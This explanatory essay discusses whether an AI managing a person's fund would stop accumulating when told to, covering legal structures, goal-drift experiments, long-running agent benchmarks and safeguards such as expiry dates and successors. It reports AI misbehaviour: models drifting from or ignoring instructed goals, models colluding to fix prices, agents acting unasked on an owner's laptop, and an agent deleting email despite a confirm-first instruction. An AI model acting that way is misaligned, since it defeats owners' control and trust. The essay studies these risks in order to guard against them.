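A trust is the conventional choice. The trustee has to be a person or a company but could let Ruth's AI choose the investments. If the trustee dies, a court can appoint another, so the accumulation can last as long as local law allows, unless the beneficiaries have the power to end it. A trustee who follows software blindly can be sued, so a careful one would probably want to check the AI's work.

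The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for software to run a company that has no owners. The founder of a limited liability company signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then resigns as the company's only member (the legal term for an owner). The company still owns its account, but no human controls the company. A model law that many American states use would dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the founding agreement can override this. Critics doubt that judges would read a business statute so generously.

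A company like this would accumulate by default, because it has no owners to receive its profits or vote to close it. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, worries that criminals would be among the first to use such companies, since the police would have nobody to arrest. He also expects states to compete to register these companies instead of stopping them. The way American states gave up the rule against perpetuities makes such competition quite plausible.

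*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the A-corp, a company that AIs run but identifiable people own. Its human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law recognises only actions that carry it. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100, and can set those permissions to expire. A change of ownership takes effect only once it is on a public record. If Ruth owned an A-corp, it would presumably pass to her heirs like any other company, so it would have living owners again once they registered.

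They also answer the objection that A-corps will accumulate resources until people lose their influence. They argue that the income from automating work has to go somewhere and might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and the tax might discourage work less among AIs than among people, because AIs may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let only those with a good record grow large.

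This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inequality, provided that voters keep control of their governments, but people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt that they will. It is less helpful against permanent deferral. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take out all the assets and close the company, but they think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to keep it going, and even let the AIs use some of its assets for their own purposes.

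Their design also relies on AIs needing resources. They expect A-corps that waste money to run out of computing and disappear, leaving the ones that look after their assets. An A-corp that wasted nothing but gave 5% a year to hospitals would also be at a disadvantage.

### Whether the AI would switch when the time came

A legal shell can keep the money together, but Ruth's plan also needs the AI to stop accumulating when the release condition is met. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to this in *Technical Report* by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, in which each step represented three months of trading.

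The researchers gave the model the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but told it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion. The model had to check whether the fund had reached that size and, once it had, sell its high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones. The researchers were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal.

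The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or sixteen simulated years, and the model then had ten steps to switch. Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measured drift by comparing the model's behaviour with a run that had no profit phase. The first compared how much of its budget the model put into clean shares. The second, drift through inaction, compared how much of the portfolio was still in high-emission shares at the end. If that figure was 45% after a profit phase and 5% without one, drift through inaction was 0.40.

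| Model | What happened after the profit phase |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and kept a few old shares only in the hardest conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Without outside pressure, bought almost entirely the right shares, but kept more old ones after longer profit phases |
| GPT-4o | Drifted substantially, and more after longer profit phases |
| GPT-4o mini | Drifted substantially after only four simulated years, even without outside pressure |

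The outside pressure came from simulated news and emails, such as a pension fund's plea for higher returns. In separate runs that required no switch, firmly telling the model that it had only one goal nearly eliminated drift. All four models in the table had similarly firm instructions, but three still drifted.

Across the models, failing to sell old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an AI that spends each year's income on hospitals but never spends the billions it has already accumulated.

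To look for the cause of the drift, the researchers also replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text. The models generally drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain most of the drift. When the researchers replaced the model's own past replies with random sentences, drift increased as the number of replies grew. A long record of doing one thing seems to make a model more likely to continue it. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

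*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, so the fund first had to cut emissions and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently identified when the first phase was over. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal without fully following it.

The results were worse when a newer model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running. After a first phase of eight simulated years, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The other models generally put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. A better AI could inherit its predecessor's habits along with its records, so Ruth may not be able to rely on each new generation of software to correct the mistakes of the last.

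In another test, the researchers changed the model's main instruction halfway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, although the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. If a successor edited Ruth's file, her agent might therefore keep pursuing the old goal.

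In both experiments, the models had to choose between two goals, and the right choice was fairly obvious. The second experiment used ten runs or fewer per test. Drift was also mostly smaller when Menon and colleagues had the models sort patients in a simulated emergency room. AI companies have released stronger models since then. The experiments show that an AI can fail to switch even when it knows it should, but they don't show how likely this is with the AI Ruth would use.

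### Sixteen simulated years and thirty real ones

The whole record of the sixteen simulated years came to little more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a novel.

Business simulations run for longer. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, an AI operates a simulated vending machine, and some runs exceed 20 million tokens. The Decoder reported that in the original version, every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then got stuck in what the researchers called a "meltdown" loop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that these breakdowns showed no clear link to the model's working memory filling up. More memory alone may therefore not prevent them.

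The second version covers a full simulated year and adds unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest between three newer models. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because the models were competing with one another. They also tried to fix prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

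Andon Labs has also given AIs real businesses to run. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports on seven physical vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) describes later work with cafes, shops and radio stations. These agents have a company that is still watching them.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. By comparison, thirty years of full-time work is about 60,000 hours.

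The gap is less alarming than it looks, because managing a fund for thirty years can be split into small tasks. Ruth's AI could reread its instructions each morning and do one day's work. The plan then depends on the instructions staying in the file. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an agent's rules can be left out when software summarises its long history to save space. Rules specific to one job, such as "start building when the fund reaches 1,000", are more likely to be lost than prohibitions on obvious harm.

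The software can easily fix this by storing the exact words of the rule separately and never summarising them. But that works only if someone has written the rule down, and Ruth's file might never mention hospitals.

### Agents nobody is watching

There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent that went on managing money after its owner died. This is only weak reassurance, because the technology is new and an agent that kept trading in a dead person's account would be hard to notice. OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI act on a person's computer without waiting for instructions, came out in November 2025.

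Simpler automation has kept running after its owner died. In 2014 a contractor in Michigan found the body of a woman who had probably been dead for about five years. Her bank had kept paying her bills automatically until her account was empty. An AI agent that earned more than it spent would not have run out of money.

The closest evidence about AI comes from companies that have forgotten their own agents. The security firm Arrakis examined thousands of these agents over twelve weeks. About 76% of those still switched on hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). The idle agents still had their passwords and connections. Arrakis's chief executive said that in most companies "nobody owns" an unused agent, so nobody removes it.

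Arrakis sells security, so it has a reason to make the problem sound serious, and some of these agents may do a job that comes up only once a quarter. They were also idle, whereas Ruth's AI would be busy. But the figures suggest that people often leave an agent's access in place after they stop thinking about it, even when the owner is alive and has an IT department.

### Expiry dates, proof of life and successors

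The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. Ruth could make her order to reinvest lapse after five years unless she renews it. The broker should enforce this limit as well as the AI, refusing any trade after that date even if the AI has lost track of the rule. At the companies Arrakis studied, 19% of agents used keys that never expired.

An expired permission only stops the trading, though. The money would still be in the account, so Ruth also needs to name a hospital for the broker to pay on that date. If the broker sells the shares, the plan no longer depends on an AI stopping after many years of accumulating. This protects the hospitals if she dies, but not if she keeps renewing the order because next year's return looks too good to miss.

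She could also require proof that she is alive. Suppose the AI asks her to confirm every three months, and there is a 1% chance that she misses a request for some harmless reason. Over thirty years she gets 120 requests, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^120 = 70%.

If the alarm requires two missed requests in a row, and misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%. But reinvestment would then continue for three more months after a real death. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, since a long illness could make her miss several, so an alarm should lead to a phone call before anybody sells anything.

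With a shorter deadline, agents may react to an owner who is only asleep. According to The Tribune's *‘60 messages in 6 hours’*, a pseudonymous AI researcher went to bed without telling two OpenClaw agents. They sent more than 60 messages in six hours, searched the laptop for emergency contacts and tried to find a way to call the emergency services. They could not make a call, but the researcher has since given them a way to do so.

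Ruth could press a button without understanding what she is confirming, so an occasional meeting with a lawyer or doctor would be better evidence of her capacity. A meeting would also be harder to fake than a message. This matters because *Governance Decay* recommends storing rules separately, and an impostor who can pass for the owner can get around that safeguard.

If the checks fail, control should pass to a person. Ruth could name a successor, and a second in case the first has died, and give them the power to amend her order. She should tell them what the money is for. They also need a way to stop the AI without its cooperation. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security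 Goalposts*, 2026).

Ruth can test these arrangements while she is alive. Once a year, her successor could tell the AI to sell some old shares and send the money to a hospital. If it doesn't arrive, she can still fix the problem. She should also avoid paying the successor a percentage of the fund, because then he would earn more the longer he put off building the hospitals.
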